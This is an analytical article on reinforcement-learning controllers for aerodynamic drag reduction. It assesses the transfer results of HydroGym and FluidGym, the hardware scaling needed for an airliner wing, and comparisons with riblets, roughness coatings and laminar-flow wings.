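In their abstract, Lagemann and colleagues report drag reductions "exceeding 90% across canonical configurations". The main text reports a reduction of about 90% only for the three-cylinder set-up, called the fluidic pinball. The reward included drag and lift but not the power needed to turn the cylinders, so the 90% is not an energy saving. Rotating a whole cylinder also gives a controller much more influence over the flow than a pair of small jets does, which probably explains much of the gap between 90% and 8%.

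The 65% figure measures training effort, not control. A differentiable solver lets the computer calculate how much the reward would rise or fall if each action changed slightly. The team added this information to PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one update. Saving computation matters most in highly turbulent three-dimensional flows, but Lagemann and colleagues warn that the calculation becomes hard to keep stable there because small changes grow quickly.

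### How the cylinder transfer tests worked

Air flowing around a cylinder separates from the surface before it reaches the back and rolls up into vortices, which leave alternately from the two sides. This lowers the pressure behind the cylinder, so most of the drag is pressure drag. A controller can reduce this drag by delaying separation or making the wake steadier, whereas the wing agents reduced friction.

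In each test, the team trained a controller in one flow with PPO, then used it in a second flow both without further training (zero-shot) and with further training there (fine-tuning). For comparison, the team trained a new controller from scratch in the second flow.

| What changed | First flow | Second flow | Reported result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reynolds number | 200 | 1,000 | About half as many training episodes |
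| Reynolds number | 1,000 | 3,900 | About half as many training episodes |
| Shape | Round cylinder | Square cylinder | About half as many training episodes |
| Dimensions | Two | Three | 50–60% less computing |

The fine-tuned controllers reduced drag in all four tests. When the Reynolds number changed, they did at least as well as before. The zero-shot results are much less clear. Lagemann and colleagues write that zero-shot performance "varies across scenarios" and that immediate transfer sometimes "appears limited", but they give no scores in the text or the supplement. Nor do they list failed transfers or state how many training runs each comparison includes.

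Unlike zero-shot transfer, fine-tuning requires training in the computationally demanding flow, which the channel method was meant to avoid. If direct training on the NACA 4412 wing took about 19 million core-hours, as estimated earlier, halving the number of episodes would still leave about 9.5 million. Training for a wing would be practical only if the transfer worked immediately or after very little extra training.

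### What faster training shows

Lagemann and colleagues argue that even when a controller does poorly at first, its faster fine-tuning shows that it has learned basic relationships between control and flow. They may be right, but this makes their claim hard to disprove, because both good and poor zero-shot results would support it.

Faster training could also have simpler explanations. A trained network may already avoid extreme actions, respond smoothly and ignore unhelpful measurements, any of which could shorten training even if the network had learned nothing deeper about the flow. One way to check would be to fine-tune a network first trained on a different task with the same sensors and jets, such as increasing drag. If it improved just as quickly, the benefit would come from these general behaviors rather than from knowledge of how to reduce drag.

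The researchers also built part of the similarity between Reynolds numbers into the environments. By default, an episode has 200 actions and lasts about 10 cycles of vortex formation at every Reynolds number, so each cycle contains about 20 actions. A controller that had learned to reverse its jets every 10 actions would stay roughly in time with the vortices in all of these flows. This is a sensible use of known physics, much like the use of wall units on the wing, but it means the agents did not have to learn how the timing changes with Reynolds number.

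The change of shape should be a harder test, because air separates from a square cylinder at its sharp corners, while on a round one the separation point can move. The jets also differ. In HydroGym's standard set-up, the round cylinder has two linked jets controlled by a single number, while the square one can have up to four independent jets. Lagemann and colleagues do not explain how they connected a controller trained on the round cylinder's jets to those on the square one. If they redesigned the jets to match, the test was easier than the change of shape suggests.

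### From two dimensions to three

The team calls moving from two dimensions to three its most stringent test. In a real cylinder wake, three-dimensional instabilities appear at Reynolds numbers between about 190 and 260, and the wake becomes fully turbulent above about 1,000. Two-dimensional simulations cannot reproduce these instabilities. At a Reynolds number of 3,900, the drag coefficient of HydroGym's cylinder is 1.68 in two dimensions and 1.07 in three.

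A controller that trains in such a distorted two-dimensional flow and still helps in the three-dimensional one has learned something useful, probably about when to push against the large vortices that both flows share. The reported 50–60% reduction in total computation also makes sense. At this Reynolds number, the three-dimensional simulation is about 88 times larger, so the two-dimensional training adds little to the total, and the controller still needed nearly half of the usual three-dimensional training.

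This test used only one kind of body, which is too little evidence for Lagemann and colleagues' claim that it "confirms universality across spatial scales", especially since the controller needed retraining. They cite earlier work on the idea, a 2024 paper by Chatzimanolakis, Weber and Koumoutsakos, *Learning in two dimensions and controlling in three*, which also dealt with round cylinders.

### Where transfer is likely to fail

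A controller for the fluidic pinball might stop working when the Reynolds number rises enough to change the wake. Regular vortices appear at a Reynolds number of about 18, the wake becomes lopsided at about 68, and it becomes chaotic above about 130. In the supplement, Lagemann and colleagues warn that control designed for the symmetrical wake may be ineffective or even harmful in the lopsided one.

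The agents' solutions also changed with the flow. At a Reynolds number of 100, they spun the two rear cylinders in opposite directions. At 150, in three dimensions, they also used the front cylinder to push the flow to one side. The team does not report trying either controller in the other flow. That test would reveal more than one between two wakes with the same basic rhythm, because the best strategy appears to differ between these flows.

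The wing studies suggest a similar limit, because a controller trained in a mismatched channel lost most of its advantage over opposition control. These controllers seem to have learned a response that works across a range of similar flows but becomes less effective as the flow changes.

### An independent benchmark

Brunton and Vinuesa, who commented on HydroGym in the University of Michigan Engineering announcement and in the press, both worked on it, so outside tests of the same ideas are valuable. *Plug-and-Play Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Large-Scale Flow Control* (Becktepe, Franz and colleagues, 2026) introduced a rival platform called FluidGym. None of the paper's four authors worked on HydroGym, although two are at the Technical University of Munich, which took part in both projects.

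FluidGym has 13 environments, each with three levels of difficulty. They cover cylinders, wings, turbulent channels and fluid heated from below. FluidGym is smaller than HydroGym, but all its flows are differentiable and run in one Python package. Becktepe and colleagues criticise HydroGym for relying on separate solvers that are hard to install and for having only two differentiable environments. That count is for the 2025 version, and HydroGym has since added differentiable nozzle flows.

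The FluidGym paper also criticises common practices in the field. Many studies compare a learned controller only with no control, start every episode from the same flow, or report a single training run. Some test a controller on the starting flows it trained on. FluidGym provides separate sets of starting flows for training, validation and testing. The published experiments used five training runs per method and ten test episodes, and took more than 25,000 GPU-hours.

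For FluidGym, Becktepe and colleagues trained controllers on a two-dimensional cylinder and copied them, with no further training, to eight sets of jets along a three-dimensional cylinder. The copied controllers reduced drag more than controllers trained in three dimensions on the easy and hard versions, but slightly less than the best of the 3D-trained controllers on the medium version. This is better evidence for zero-shot transfer between cylinders than HydroGym's tests, because the FluidGym team compared the results directly and gave confidence intervals.

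The result may also reflect incomplete training in the three-dimensional flow. A controller fully trained there should do at least as well as one trained only in two dimensions, so if it does worse, its training was probably too short or got stuck. The test therefore shows that training with less computation per simulation can work better when total computing time is limited, which is useful in practice, but not that the two-dimensional controller's strategy is the best possible.

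In a second test, closer to the wing work, Becktepe and colleagues (the FluidGym team) trained agents in a small turbulent channel and moved them to a larger one. These agents did much better than agents trained in the large channel from the start, but they only about matched opposition control, which the controllers of Wang and colleagues beat in their channels. The two teams used different algorithms and settings, and the FluidGym team kept its software's standard settings instead of tuning them. The lead over opposition control may therefore depend on careful set-up. The move was also easy, because turbulence near the wall is much the same in a small channel as in a large one.

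### Which algorithm learns best

HydroGym's cylinder transfer tests used PPO, an algorithm that more than 75% of flow control studies use, according to a survey that Becktepe and colleagues cite. In their benchmark, another algorithm, SAC, reliably beat PPO at every level of difficulty when a single agent controlled the flow. SAC reuses stored experience, while PPO learns only from recent experience. With many agents, the two performed similarly, probably because the agents together collected so much experience that reusing it mattered less. PPO was slightly better in the turbulent channels.

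This ranking matters for HydroGym's savings because halving PPO's training time is less impressive if another algorithm could learn from scratch just as quickly. HydroGym's baselines did not include SAC, and FluidGym's did not include TD3, the algorithm behind the wing controllers, so neither benchmark shows whether SAC or TD3 is better. Becktepe and colleagues also acknowledge that five training runs are few for separating algorithms whose results are close.

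The two platforms gave broadly similar results for differentiable solvers. In FluidGym's simplest cylinder flow, a method that learned only from the slope of the reward needed roughly 10 times fewer steps than PPO and 100 times fewer than SAC. It cut drag by 7.2%, compared with about 8% for SAC. But its performance worsened with further training, and each step took longer to compute. In a more turbulent heated flow, it clearly beat PPO but was only about level with SAC.

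### The proposal for a foundation model

Lagemann and colleagues hope for a foundation model, one large controller trained across HydroGym's flows that could handle a new flow immediately or after a little extra training.

The transfer results make the idea worth trying, but they do not test its central assumption that training on a wider variety of flows produces a better controller for an unfamiliar flow. In every reported transfer, the team trained the controller on one flow and applied it to a related one. The team does not report training one controller on several flows, or transferring one from a cylinder wake to a turbulent channel.

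The comparison with language models also has a practical limit, because a language model uses text for every task, while the inputs and outputs of flow controllers vary from one flow to another. A wing agent receives two air velocities and sets one jet. The pinball controller receives measurements from around three cylinders and sets three rotation speeds. In the narrowed pipe, the controller changes a temperature. HydroGym's common commands make these problems easy to run, but do not give their measurements and actions a shared meaning. Lagemann and colleagues recognise part of this problem and call for networks that account for physical context, such as by taking the shape and Reynolds number as inputs.

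A fair test of the proposal would need several features:

- Researchers would keep a whole family of flows out of training, such as all the cavities, and not just one Reynolds number.
- They would fix the network and the scaling of its inputs beforehand, and count any data they needed from the new flow.
- They would compare the model with a good hand-written rule, a controller trained in the new flow and one transferred from the most similar single flow.
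- They would train versions on one, five and twenty flows with the same total computing, to find out whether variety helps.
- They would repeat the training several times and publish every result, including cases where control increased drag.

As a first step, the HydroGym team could run each of its existing controllers, without retraining, in every other flow that has the same sensors and means of control. A table of the results, including failures, would show how quickly performance falls as the flows become less alike.

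## Wind tunnels, flight tests and the distance to a real aircraft

Lagemann and colleagues have run their wing agents only in simulations and treat laboratory experiments as a later step. The simulated wing's Reynolds number is also much lower than an airliner's. Its Re_c is 200,000, compared with 10 million to 100 million in many industrial flows, and the highest Re_c on the HydroGym platform is only 400,000. At higher Reynolds numbers, the eddies near the surface are smaller relative to the wing, so sensors and jets would have to be smaller too. The larger eddies further from the surface, which near-wall control barely affects, also grow stronger.

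### The hardware an airliner wing would need

Wall units, which scale lengths and times by friction and viscosity, make it possible to estimate how small and fast the hardware would have to be. Consider an airliner cruising at 240 metres per second at an altitude of 11 kilometres, where the viscosity ν is about 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ m²/s. For a chord of 5 metres:

Re_c = 240 × 5 / (3.9 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 31 million

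The friction velocity can be estimated by assuming that the wing has the same average friction as a flat plate under a turbulent boundary layer. *DMR effect on drag reduction of a streamlined body* (Yakeno, Okuizumi and colleagues, 2026) compares its wind-tunnel results with a standard formula for such a plate, c_f = 0.074/Re^0.2. At a Reynolds number of 31 million, the formula gives an average friction coefficient of 0.0024, which makes the friction velocity about 3.4% of the flight speed. Air passes over the top of a lifting wing faster than the flight speed, so 3.5%, or 8.4 metres per second, is a reasonable figure. One wall unit of length is then just under 5 micrometres, and one wall unit of time is about 0.55 microseconds.

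The table below shows the HydroGym settings applied to this wing, a model wing with a 20-centimetre chord at 15 metres per second, and a shallow channel of slow-moving water.

| | Water channel | Model wing | Airliner wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction velocity, also the top jet speed | 0.014 m/s | about 0.7 m/s | 8.4 m/s |
| Measuring height (15 wall units) | 1.1 mm | about 0.3 mm | 0.07 mm |
| Spacing of slow streaks (100 wall units) | 7 mm | about 2 mm | 0.5 mm |
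| Jet updates per second | 330 | nearly 60,000 | 3 million |

*An energy-efficient pathway to turbulent drag reduction* (Marusic, Chandran and colleagues, 2021) puts Re_τ at about 6,000 halfway along a Boeing 787 wing. In the example, 6,000 wall units come to 2.8 centimetres, a plausible thickness for the boundary layer, so the inputs are consistent with each other. The example ignores compressibility and the wing's sweep, and friction varies along the chord, so the sizes could easily be off by a fifth.

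Three million updates a second is probably more than the flow requires. According to Marusic and colleagues, small eddies make the friction fluctuate most strongly over periods of 80 to 100 wall units of time, which means about 20,000 times a second on the airliner wing. Ten updates per fluctuation would be roughly 200,000 a second, which is still very fast for a device that has to move air.

The jets would also have little time to respond. On the simulated NACA 4412, changes in the speed measured near the surface preceded changes in friction by only 6 to 8 wall units of time, or about 4 microseconds on the airliner. Electronics could evaluate a network with 33 adjustable numbers in that time, but the air in a tiny jet takes a while to start moving. Jets that act late could increase drag. *Coupled dynamics of wall pressure and transpiration* (2024) notes in a review of earlier work that changing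 the timing of opposition control relative to its measurements can either improve it or greatly increase drag. Sensors placed upstream would give the jets more time, and researchers have used them to improve opposition control at low Reynolds numbers.

The number of jets may be the greatest obstacle. If each jet covered a patch 18 wall units long and 9 wide, the size of the largest grid cells on the simulated wing's surface, one square metre of airliner wing would need nearly 300 million jets. Spacing them 25 wall units apart in both directions would reduce the number to about 75 million and still put four jets across each pair of neighbouring streaks.

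### Measuring the flow from the surface

A probe sticking up 0.07 millimetres from the skin would disturb the air it measures, and its height would have to be very accurate. *Drag-reduction strategies in wall-bounded turbulent flows using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) reports that opposition control significantly increased drag in the larger of two simulated channels when it measured the flow 30 wall units from the wall, which is only 0.14 millimetres on the airliner wing.

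Sensors set flush with the surface would avoid the problem, since they could measure friction or pressure at the wall and a neural network could estimate the velocities above it. Zhou, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Reinforcement-learning-based control of turbulent channel flows at high Reynolds numbers*, trace the idea to 1997, when Lee and colleagues trained a small network to set the jets from the sideways friction on a channel wall. More recently, Han and Huang (2020) and another team led by Lee (2023) trained networks to predict the vertical velocity at the usual measuring height from wall measurements alone, which let them reproduce opposition control without a probe in the flow. The 2023 work used simulated channels with an Re_τ of 180 and 360. Zhou and colleagues still gave their controllers exact velocities from 15 wall units above the wall, and acknowledge that these may be difficult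 to measure in practice.

The wing data from Wang and colleagues indicate roughly how much information a wall sensor would lose. At about 65% of the chord on the NACA 4412, the speed at the measuring height had a correlation of 0.58 with the friction fluctuations. Squaring this gives 0.34, so a simple linear estimate from one friction sensor would recover only about a third of the variation in that speed. A network that combines readings from many neighbouring sensors should do better, because streaks leave long, recognisable patterns on the wall.

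The loss matters because the learned controllers get most of their advantage over opposition control from information about speed along the surface. A controller with sensors only on the wall would have to estimate both that speed and the vertical velocity from noisy readings. Wang and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, filling in sparse measurements with diffusion models, the type of network that generates images. The wing tests did not include this.

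### How near-wall control weakens at higher Reynolds numbers

Even with perfect sensors and jets, the agents would probably cut friction on an airliner wing by less than 38%, because control of the near-wall eddies becomes less effective as the Reynolds number rises. Zhou and colleagues measured this decline in simulated channels. Their best learned controllers cut friction by 35.6% at an Re_τ of about 180, by 30.4% at 550 and by 27.7% at 1,000. The reduction from opposition control fell from 24.0% to 22.0% and then 18.5%. The team trained new controllers at each Reynolds number, so the decline does not come from using a controller in a flow it wasn't trained on.

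These results also depended on stronger jets than HydroGym allows. The best controllers could blow and suck at up to three times the friction velocity. When Zhou and colleagues limited the jets to the friction velocity, as on the HydroGym wing, the learned controller did slightly better than opposition control at 180 (24.9% against 24.0%) but slightly worse at 550 (20.8% against 22.0%). The HydroGym agents might do better, because Zhou's controllers measured only the speed along the surface and were rewarded for weakening turbulence rather than reducing friction. Still, a lead over opposition control on a small wing may not carry over to a large one.

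Part of the decline is a matter of arithmetic. Successful control lets the main flow move faster relative to the friction velocity. One theory, which *Reynolds number effect on drag reduction in pipe flows* (2023) summarises, holds that this gain in speed, ΔU⁺, is the same at every Reynolds number when expressed in wall units. If U⁺ is the speed of the uncontrolled main flow divided by the friction velocity, then approximately:

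friction cut = 1 − [U⁺ / (U⁺ + ΔU⁺)]²

On the HydroGym wing, U⁺ is about 20, so a cut of 38% corresponds to a ΔU⁺ of 5.4. On the airliner wing, U⁺ is about 29, so the same ΔU⁺ would cut friction by only 29%.

The large outer eddies also weaken the drag reduction by disturbing the flow beneath them. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, ΔU⁺ itself fell from 5.2 at an Re_τ of 180 to 4.3 at 550. At 550, the jets still created a virtual wall, a level that little fluid crosses, but it formed closer to the real wall, and the turbulent mixing that remained there was about three times as strong as at 180.

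A wind-tunnel experiment by Marusic and colleagues gives a better idea of what happens at the Reynolds number of a real wing, though it used a different method, moving the surface itself. Part of the floor of a large wind tunnel at the University of Melbourne was made of 48 slats that slid from side to side, timed to form a wave that travelled upstream. The moving area was 2.4 metres long and 0.6 metres wide. They measured friction directly, with a floating section of floor attached to a force sensor, and also calculated it from air speeds very close to the surface.

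When the slats moved quickly enough to disturb the small near-wall eddies, friction fell by 25% at an Re_τ of 6,000, compared with 30% in a simulation at an Re_τ of 951. This result is encouraging for the HydroGym approach because it shows that acting on the near-wall cycle can still cut friction substantially at an airliner's Reynolds number. However, moving the slats used far more power than it saved, for a net loss of at least 20%. The HydroGym jets should do better, since their modelled power is small.

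Researchers often describe the decline with a power law, in which the friction cut is proportional to Re_τ^(−γ). A larger γ means a faster decline. Gatti and Quadrio collected several estimates of γ for sideways wall motion in *Reynolds-dependence of turbulent skin-friction drag reduction induced by spanwise forcing* (2015). The table also includes values calculated from the results of Zhou and Marusic and their colleagues, and shows the result of applying each value to a 38% cut at an Re_τ of 200.

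| Basis of the estimate | γ | Friction cut at Re_τ = 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Early simulations of oscillating walls, Re_τ from 100 to 400 | 0.2–0.4 | 10–19% |
| Learned controllers in channels, Re_τ from 180 to 1,000 | 0.15 | 23% |
| Fast wall motion, simulation and wind tunnel, Re_τ from 951 to 6,000 | 0.10 | 27% |
| Theoretical extrapolation for moving walls, Re_τ up to 20,600 | 0.04 | 33% |

The estimates vary widely, and most come from experiments with moving walls rather than jets. The values in the middle rows deserve the most weight because Zhou and colleagues tested the most similar controllers and Marusic and colleagues measured at the right Reynolds number. A friction cut of roughly a quarter therefore seems a fair guess for an airliner wing with ideal hardware.

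The agents would also need a simulation to train in. A channel that matched the airliner's boundary layer would have an Re_τ of around 6,000, about 29 times that of the HydroGym training channel. If computing grows with the cube of the Reynolds number, simulating it would take more than 20,000 times as much. Lagemann and colleagues hope that agents can train in channels that need little computing and then work on industrial flows, but for an airliner that would mean using a controller well outside the conditions it trained in. Wang and colleagues' mismatch test covered a factor of two in Re_θ, only a small part of that difference.

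### Acting on larger eddies

The Melbourne team also found a method that improves as the Reynolds number rises. Large eddies account for about 8% of the fluctuations in friction at an Re_τ of 1,000 and about 30% at 100,000. The team therefore slowed the slats to match the timing of these eddies. The slower movement cut friction by only 1.6% in a simulation at an Re_τ of 951, but by 13% in the wind tunnel at 12,800.

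Slower slats also use much less power. For this kind of motion, the power needed is proportional to the frequency raised to 5/2, so moving the slats the same distance at a tenth of the frequency takes about 300 times less power. With slow movement, the estimated net result went from a loss of 4% at an Re_τ of 951 to a saving of about 10% at 9,700. The estimate assumes an ideal mechanism with no friction or electrical losses.

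This is good evidence that controlling small eddies is not the only way to cut friction at high Reynolds numbers. It does not provide a ready design for a wing, because the movements would have to be much faster on an airliner. A cycle of 1,000 wall units of time meant 15 movements a second in the wind tunnel, but would mean about 1,800 on the airliner wing. With the settings that produced the 13% cut, a slat would have to swing 2 millimetres to each side almost 3,000 times a second, so some other device would have to produce the sideways motion of the air.

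Reinforcement learning might find a way to use jets on the larger eddies, but simple rules have not worked so far. Abbassi and colleagues (2017) and Guseva and Jiménez (2022) tried to extend opposition control to eddies further from the wall. Neither attempt reduced drag by a statistically significant amount, according to *Coupled dynamics of wall pressure and transpiration*.

### Learned controllers in the laboratory

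Reinforcement learning has already worked in physical flows, mostly ones with large, slow eddies. In 2020, Fan and colleagues used it to control two small rotating cylinders behind a larger one in a towing tank. After tens of runs, the agent found a strategy about as good as the best one from a long series of planned experiments. That same year, Shimomura and colleagues trained a network to keep air attached to an airfoil at a high angle. The network used surface pressure measurements to adjust a plasma actuator, an electrical device that pushes the air next to it. In 2024, Xiang and colleagues applied learned control to the flow over a step.

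These three experiments used controllers to prevent flow from separating from a surface or to act on flow that had already separated. None targeted turbulent friction on a wing. A few devices can control separation because the eddies are about as large as the body or the separated region. Cutting turbulent friction, however, requires a dense array of devices, each smaller than a streak.

Physical experiments that targeted turbulent friction, such as those of Marusic and colleagues and those in *Experimental Control of Turbulent Boundary Layers with In-plane Travelling Waves*, moved the surface in a pattern fixed in advance, without using sensors or learning to guide the motion. The HydroGym wing test combines a learned controller, feedback from the near-wall flow and a curved wing surface. The laboratory studies tested these elements only separately or not at all.

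A wind tunnel would produce data far faster than a simulation. The averages on the simulated wing take about a quarter of a second of flight to settle, which requires roughly a million core-hours to compute but would take only a quarter of a second in a tunnel. If suitable sensors and jets existed, agents could train directly on a physical wing, and the shortage of computing that led both teams to use channels would no longer matter. Using water instead of air would make the hardware requirements easier to meet, because the measuring height would be about a millimetre and the system would need only a few hundred updates a second.

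### Rough coatings, riblets and laminar wings

Passive methods need no sensors or power and have got much further in physical tests. *Aeroshark* (Kuntzagk, 2024) describes a film of the same name that has cut the drag of a Boeing 777 in flight. Its surface has tiny grooves, called riblets, that imitate shark skin. NASA (2026) has been testing a wing shaped to keep more of the airflow laminar. Yakeno and colleagues at Tohoku University in Japan tested a slightly rough coating in a wind tunnel. The percentages for these methods refer to very different quantities.

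| Method | Evidence | Reduction | What the percentage refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| HydroGym jets | Simulation | 38% | Friction over part of one side of a wing section |
| HydroGym jets | Simulation | 11% | Total drag of the same section, which produced no lift |
| Slow wall motion | Wind tunnel | 13% | Friction on a flat test surface |
| Rough coating | Wind tunnel | Up to 43.6% | Total drag of a streamlined body, at the most favourable speed |
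| Riblet film | Airliner in flight | About 0.9% | Total drag of a Boeing 777 in cruise |
| NASA's laminar wing | Computer estimate | Up to 10% | Yearly fuel use of a large, long-range airliner |

The rough coating gave the largest reduction but may have the narrowest application. The test body was a 1.07-metre cylinder with tapered ends, not a wing. Magnets held it in the air, so no supporting rod could disturb the flow. Two rows of tape near the nose helped trigger turbulence. As the flow became turbulent, drag began to climb at a Reynolds number (based on the body's length) of about 1.9 million on the smooth body and about 2.2 million on the coated one.

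Yakeno and colleagues measured the 43.6% reduction at a Reynolds number of about 2.25 million, where the flow over the smooth body was already becoming turbulent and the flow over the coated one had barely started to. According to flat-plate formulas, turbulent friction at this Reynolds number is more than four times as high as laminar friction, so a small delay in the transition to turbulence makes a very large difference. The HydroGym agents worked on reducing friction in air that is already turbulent, and the coating result does not show that roughness can nearly halve friction there.

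The effect also depends on conditions. In the first round of tests, a coating of glass beads cut drag by up to 34.4% with the tape, but without it the coating made the air turbulent earlier and increased drag. The coatings in the second round, which had small pits instead of beads, kept drag below that of the smooth body up to a Reynolds number of 3.6 million, the highest tested. On an airliner wing at a Reynolds number of 31 million, turbulence normally begins much nearer the front, and a coating would have to delay it under far harsher conditions.

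Tohoku University's *Microscale Roughness Breakthrough Defies 80 Years of Fluid Dynamics* (2026) exaggerated in announcing that the result had overturned a long-standing assumption that smoother surfaces have less drag. Yakeno and colleagues credit experiments from the 1990s, in which a Japanese group studied the drag of rough surfaces and William Saric's group in the United States delayed turbulence with small, separate bumps. Their new contribution was to directly measure how much random roughness reduces drag on a freely floating body.

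### What happened when riblets reached an airliner

Riblets are the most useful comparison for the HydroGym jets because they also act on turbulent friction and have to match the size of near-wall eddies. According to Kuntzagk, they work best at about 17 wall units and increase drag above about 28. These sizes are 0.08 and 0.13 millimetres on the example wing. Manufacturers can therefore already cover large surfaces with structures almost as small as the jets would need to be, although riblets have no moving parts.

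The film cuts friction by up to 8% where it works best. Kuntzagk estimated that covering the whole fuselage and the wings of a Boeing 777 would cut total drag by 2.2% to 3.6%. In practice, the film has to be kept off laminar areas, complicated curves and places with heavy wear or spilled hydraulic fluid. The first Boeing 777 application left out the wings because of certification problems and covered only the fuselage and engine housings. The measured drag reduction in cruise was about 0.9%.

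The aircraft's drag fell from 2.2% above its official value to 1.3% above it after the film went on. Changes in weight, wind, temperature and balance can easily hide such a small difference, so engineers corrected for them using more than 30,000 data points per flight. A small drag reduction from jets would be just as hard to confirm on an airliner.

Certification would probably be harder for jets than for riblet film. Riblets make the boundary layer slightly thinner, which changes the forces on the aircraft. Engineers ran more than 100 flow calculations for each aircraft type to study these effects. The film also has to survive temperatures from −60 to 40 °C, ultraviolet light, de-icing fluid and fuel. Jets would need openings less than a tenth of a millimetre wide that stay clear under the same conditions. Jets could also fail on one wing and keep working on the other, so the aircraft would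 have to be safe with uneven drag and lift.

### NASA's laminar-flow flights

NASA's approach delays turbulence instead of weakening it. Keeping air laminar is difficult on the swept-back wings of airliners because air also moves sideways along the wing, and this crossflow can make the boundary layer turbulent early. The shape of the Crossflow Attenuated Natural Laminar Flow (CATNLF) wing reduces this effect. The HydroGym test had no crossflow because its wing was straight.

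The estimate that an aircraft like the Boeing 777 could use up to 10% less fuel a year comes from a NASA computer study done between 2014 and 2017. A wind-tunnel test in 2018 confirmed that the shape kept the flow laminar for longer. On 29 January 2026, NASA flew a model wing, about a metre tall, mounted like a fin under an F-15 research jet. IT-Online reported that this was the first of up to 15 planned flights and that an infrared camera recorded heat patterns on the model to show where the flow was laminar.

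In June, NASA (2026) wrote that the flights had gathered critical data on laminar flow, but it gave no drag figure. The 10% is therefore still a computer estimate, like the HydroGym results, although the wing has passed a wind-tunnel test and flown at airliner altitudes. The 10% estimate is also a much larger claim than an 11% drag reduction on a wing section, because it refers to a whole aircraft's fuel use over a year.

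### From drag to fuel

The riblet measurements can be used to convert a drag reduction into a fuel saving. On a flight from Zurich to San Francisco with 93 tonnes of fuel, the film's 0.9% cut in cruise drag would save 670 to 750 kilograms, or 0.7% to 0.8%. The aircraft could then take off with less fuel, and the lower weight would increase the saving to 1.0% or 1.1%. Without this weight effect, a 0.5% cut in cruise drag would save a little over 0.4% of the fuel by the same ratio.

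This conversion can't be used for HydroGym's 11%, because the ratio applies to the drag of a whole aircraft and the 11% is for an isolated section of wing with no fuselage, tail or engines. It would wrongly give a fuel saving of about 9%, or more than 8 tonnes on the same flight. The section also had no drag from producing lift, which is a large part of an airliner's total. Kuntzagk's estimates show the effect of this drag. Full riblet coverage would cut total drag by 3.6% on a Boeing 777 weighing 185 tonnes but by only 2.2% at 320 tonnes, when the wings have to produce much more lift.

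A better estimate starts with the share of an airliner's drag that comes from the area under control. Zhou and colleagues put friction at about half of an aircraft's total drag. *Experimental Control of Turbulent Boundary Layers with In-plane Travelling Waves* attributes half to turbulent friction on the fuselage alone, which is hard to reconcile with that figure and probably too high. Suppose that friction makes up half of the drag and that the wings account for a third of the friction. Jets over 61% of the chord on the upper surface would then act on:

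½ × ⅓ × ½ × 0.61 ≈ 5% of the aircraft's total drag

If the jets cut friction on the upper surface of the wings by 38%, the aircraft's total drag would fall by about 1.9%. A more realistic 25% cut would reduce drag by about 1.3% and save slightly above 1% of the fuel. Powering the jets and carrying their equipment would reduce that saving. Treating the lower surface of the wings as well could roughly double the saving, and treating the fuselage could add more, but each would require many more jets. Covering only the upper surface would save about as much fuel as riblet film already does on the fuselage.
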